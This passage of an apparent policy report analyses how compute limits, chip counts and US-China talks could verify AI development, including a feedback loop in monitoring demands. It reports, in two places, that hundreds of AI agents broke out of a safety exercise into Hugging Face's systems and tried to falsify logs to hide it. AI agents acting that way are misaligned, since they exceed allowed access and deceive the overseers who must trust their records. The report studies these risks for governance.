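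OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, illustrates the problem for rules based on training. It scored about 13 points higher on Epoch's index than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is more than the recent gap between open and closed models. Epoch's rough estimate of o1's training compute assumes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with relatively little extra training. If that assumption is right, a rule that counted training compute would have treated the two models almost alike. Some of the gain came from the extra training, and the scores do not separate that part from the effect of longer answers.

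In a more extreme comparison from Epoch's table, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, have nearly equal scores, but Kimi K2.5 was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted Kimi K2.5 and banned Grok 4. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch thinks the model was inefficient for its size. Kimi K2.5 also came out more than six months later and benefited from better methods. Even if Grok 4 used only 20 times as much training compute, rather than 86 times, a monitor who knew only the training compute would have ranked the two models wrongly.

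Chips matter again when a trained model is in use, because a user who needs thousands of long attempts also needs the hardware to run them. But the monitor faces the same difficulty as before, because the user can spread the work over many small sites or rent hardware from ordinary data centres.

### Whether proliferation is already beyond control

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) makes a case for pessimism on the grounds that current rules assume a world of "Big Compute", where dangerous models come from a few large, visible data centres. Smaller models, hidden or decentralised training and open release would all undermine that assumption. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. He admits that progress in shrinking models may plateau. Later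 evidence mostly supports the trend he describes. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched leading ones within a year.

Epoch's April 2026 essay gives reasons to think the leading AI companies will stay ahead. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Leading companies use most of their compute for experiments, which teach their staff what works. An imitator who learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Leaders can also hire the imitators' researchers and copy their published ideas.

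Know-how does spread, though. Epoch notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Interconnects describes Kimi K3 as the work of a company that executed known methods well with far fewer resources than its American rivals. Kimi K3 is evidence that a company need not be among the richest to come close to the frontier, but it does not show that a small laboratory could do the same.

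Epoch's argument is about who will have the best model, while non-proliferation depends on how many people can obtain a model that is dangerous enough. If an ability is dangerous even when others have better models, a lead of four to seven months only delays its spread. AISI values the delay because defenders can use it to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Chips, scale and know-how are a stronger barrier to matching a leader's whole operation, with its millions of agents and a better model every few months, than to obtaining one dangerous model.

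Leading companies could lengthen the delay by restricting their strongest models to internal use or selected customers, which would also leave distillers with weaker models to imitate. This works only while those companies can protect the weights and no comparable developer publishes its own. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some supporters of open release object to tighter rules because openness also helps defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

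## What the United States and China believe about AI and power

Open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. Whether that should worry a government depends on how important it thinks a few months' lead is. If the leader could use those months to gain permanent superiority, every large training run would matter, but if power comes from decades of ordinary use in factories and offices, the lag would hardly matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such beliefs affect how hard monitoring is. They could cite Logan's archival evidence of how leaders judged the nuclear balance. No comparable archive is open for AI, so the evidence has to come from published theories, official documents and the two governments' actions.

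### Three theories of AI power

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI systems able to do AI research could improve so quickly that the state controlling them would gain a lasting monopoly on power. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a rival that saw this coming would try to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It needs no treaty, but each state has to learn what the other is training early enough to stop it.

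Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and might only delay it. The history of the bomb also gives reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but could neither stop the Soviet programme nor get Moscow to accept its plan for control. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that an AI lead might matter more because AI, unlike the bomb, could help design its own successors.

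Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the race to invent gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that gained most spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led in chemicals before 1914 and Japan in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but neither became the leading economy. The United States rose before 1914 because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried new machine tools from one industry to the next. Ding has only three cases, and in all of them people had to learn the new technology. AI might spread faster if it can do some of the adapting itself.

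In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even slower effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them, which takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation as a general policy for AI because they think it cannot be enforced, and would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Their argument about slow adoption is stronger for hospitals and banks than for attackers, because a criminal can download a model that can break into computers and use it without reorganising a company.

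### What each theory would count

A government that holds the first theory needs to know about every very large training run, including hidden ones. One that agrees with Ding would want to know the total number of chips and how widely firms use AI, much of which it could learn from sales figures and business surveys. One that agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would count accidents and attacks.

The demand formula in the report's first section shows how far apart the required standards could be. The table uses the same benefit of 5 and the same 20 per cent chance of cheating as that section, but the losses and response times are invented.

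| Theory | Loss from undetected cheating | Required chance of timely detection | Time left to respond | Required chance per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is decisive | 2,000 | 98.75% | 3 months | 77% |
| Power comes from wide use | 50 | 50% | 5 years | About 1% |
| AI is a normal technology | 20 | None | Any | None |

In the last row, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the benefit, so the government could sign without any monitoring.

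How much error in a count is tolerable also depends on the theory. If about a million of the world's leading AI chips remain untraced, the count is off by about 5 per cent. An official comparing two economies could accept that error, but one who feared a single decisive training run could not, because the missing chips would be enough for many large runs.

Verification is most needed under the first theory, but a leading state that holds this theory has less interest in it. The state expects its lead to bring lasting dominance, so it gains little from an agreement that would warn its rival, however good the monitoring. The rival has strong reason to want such an agreement. Under the second and third theories, an agreement would be much easier to verify, but the two states would have less reason to negotiate it.

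### American policy: a lead, but which lead?

American officials of both parties have talked as though the lead itself matters. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI.

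The official documents are more mixed than the speeches. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, but argued in it that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, held AI back more than any lack of models. That is close to Ding's view. The White House also recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, to keep them out of rival countries. It did not ask for the right to see what Chinese developers computed on them.

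Beliefs are harder to infer from conduct. On 20 November Trump said that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, and that if America did not sell chips the Chinese would "make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in a television interview that week he suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. This position fits a belief that the gap between the two countries matters more than China's total computing power, but it fits equally well with a wish to earn money from exports or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. A government convinced that one large training run could decide everything should be reluctant to sell even second-best chips, because enough of them can do the work of the best.

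Cabinet members also disagree about selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured it, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been more hawkish. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule against remote access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese analyst would have trouble inferring a single American theory of power from these decisions, which might be better explained by which official had more influence at the time.

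Some American politicians oppose both selling AI technology and racing to develop it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Chinese policy: use, self-reliance and some ambition

Chinese planning documents put more weight on the use of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and set targets for the industry's size. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy called for the use of new AI devices and agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

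Chinese officials tell foreign audiences that AI should be shared. In November 2026, reporters asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles. China is behind in chips and ahead in open models, so its government would probably take this position whatever it privately believed.

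Some of China's actions support the stated view. Its companies publish strong models for anyone to use, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations by July, mostly in the global South. China has also bought few of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows it to buy. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip supply. If so, China is accepting less computing power now in return for independence later, which makes little sense for a state that expects a decisive breakthrough within a year or two. But Bessent is a party to the dispute, and Nvidia's own halt to shipments could also explain the low purchases.

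However, some people in China do believe in pursuing frontier AI, though outsiders know little about how much they influence Xi. Chinese companies have rented restricted chips abroad, and Americans have accused them of copying American models through false accounts. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was pursuing AI with general human abilities and that its problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council also describes Chinese efforts to use AI to make military decisions faster than an adversary can.

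These differences affect what each government would want to verify. In the SALT talks, each superpower proposed a definition of strategic weapons that made its own side look weaker. By the same logic, Washington might stress smuggled chips, rented computing and copied models, while Beijing might point to America's far larger stock of chips and ask about training inside American laboratories. This is an inference, since neither government has published a proposal for verified limits. Limits based on a simple count of chips would also require agreement on how many China could have, and Beijing is unlikely to sign anything that makes its present disadvantage permanent.

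### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that even if both governments wanted some warning of what the other was doing, attempts to provide it could undermine themselves. He imagines an agreement under which both countries would declare in advance any training run above a stated size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong.

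The inspected state would worry about what else its rival could learn. Even summary reports, collected over months, could show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and breakdowns could show how reliable the country's computers were. The rival could combine such data with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, and store it all until better AI could extract more. The inspected state would therefore have to assume the worst case when deciding how much access to offer, and would offer less.

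Less access leaves more doubt about compliance. Legislators, generals and intelligence agencies, whose consent the agreement needs, can cite that doubt to call for a stricter standard. To meet it, monitors must ask for more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring tools do not necessarily help, because the tools that find a forbidden run can also uncover secrets. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave the two sides with less room to agree.

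Each step is plausible, but whether the loop prevents agreement depends on how strong it is. Suppose that an initial demand for 10 units of access alarms the other side, which restricts its cooperation and so prompts a further demand r times as large, and so on. The total demand is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, demands settle at 20. If it is 0.9, they settle at 100, and at 1 or above they never settle. Daley gives good reasons to think r is above zero but does not estimate its size. A value of 0.5 would slow negotiations without ruining them.

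Iraq before 2003 is the clearest example of a loop that did not settle, because Saddam Hussein's fear of spies and American suspicion of his obstruction reinforced each other. In the test-ban talks, by contrast, better seismology led the United States to ask for fewer inspections even though the Soviets feared spying, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

Daley's account underrates how much a government limits its demands for access when it must grant the same access in return. In the INF talks, the United States reduced its demands once Soviet inspectors stood to gain the same rights in America. American laboratories hold secrets that China would like to have, so the risk of exposing them should restrain Washington too. It would not restrain rules that apply only to chips sold abroad.

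Daley proposes joint technical trials, which he expects to slow the loop but not break it. Before governments commit to positions, agencies, companies and independent scientists would test what a monitoring system can detect, how fast it gives warning and what information it leaks. He wants the host to be able to check which data the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The testers would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to try, repeat one another's work and publish ranges of uncertainty. A trusted panel could keep the details of successful cheating secret.

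Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It shows that rival states can do technical work together before they agree on a treaty. The 1959 talks are less encouraging, because American and Soviet scientists split along national lines. Their governments had positions to defend by then, which supports Daley's advice to start early, but the scientists had so little data that a split would probably have been possible anyway.

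The other difficulty is that better training methods could make a training run much easier to hide before a long trial ended. Daley therefore wants short trials that can begin in each country separately or among unofficial experts. These trials could reduce false alarms about technology, but they could not persuade a leader who expects a decisive advantage to warn the other side. Daley accepts that his proposal assumes a shared interest that may not exist.

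### The dialogue that began in September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments held a first session on it in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

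When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" for AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

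Bessent suggested that the talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The second topic is non-proliferation in the strict sense. Neither government wants terrorists to have such tools, whichever of them leads the race, so they are more likely to find a common interest here than in limits on their own laboratories. It is also a sensitive subject for Chinese policy because China's leading companies publish their models.

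Even an incident channel requires some domestic monitoring. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notified the other. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the United States would have assured Beijing that it was an accident. Beijing would have had no independent way to check, and the most useful evidence would have been in an American company's files.

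On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Shared tests could help later negotiations, since governments that measure danger differently cannot easily agree on a limit. But exchanging methods does not give either government the right to test the other's unreleased models.

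Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark, that the countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

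TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which actions count as major. Compliance seems hard to monitor. A satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. An inspector in the command post could watch the officer approve it, but could not tell whether he had thought about it or simply accepted the machine's advice. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to accept the advice without thinking. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, also without any means of verification. Such promises rely on self-interest instead of monitoring, but they may still be worth making because neither side gains much from a machine that starts a war by mistake.

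The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November. None of the terms announced up to then gave either country the right to inspect the other's data centres, count its chips or examine its models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

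### What slowing AI down would require

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of AI far more capable than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path". Ansari shared the essay and repeated her demand for a pause and a ban. Trump told reporters he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

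A pause would be the simplest of these proposals to verify, because any training run above the permitted size would be a violation. Monitors would still have to find hidden sites, and the limit would have to be lowered as training methods improved. Companies would also still have enormous data centres they could lawfully use to run existing models, so inspectors would have to check inside them that the computers weren't being used for prohibited training.

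Slowing AI development is harder to verify than stopping it, because monitors must measure how much development takes place as well as whether it does. Even if the size of training runs were frozen, progress would continue as methods improved. If better methods tripled what a developer got from the same amount of computation each year, a government that wanted to limit progress to a doubling each year would have to cut the permitted size by a third annually. The United States and China would need to agree on the rate of improvement, but researchers' estimates of it vary widely and companies have reason to understate it.

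A ban on superintelligence would require an agreed test of what a model can do, applied while the model is still inside the laboratory. Testing just before public release would be too late to prevent some of the dangers. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise and reached the outside world without a product launch.
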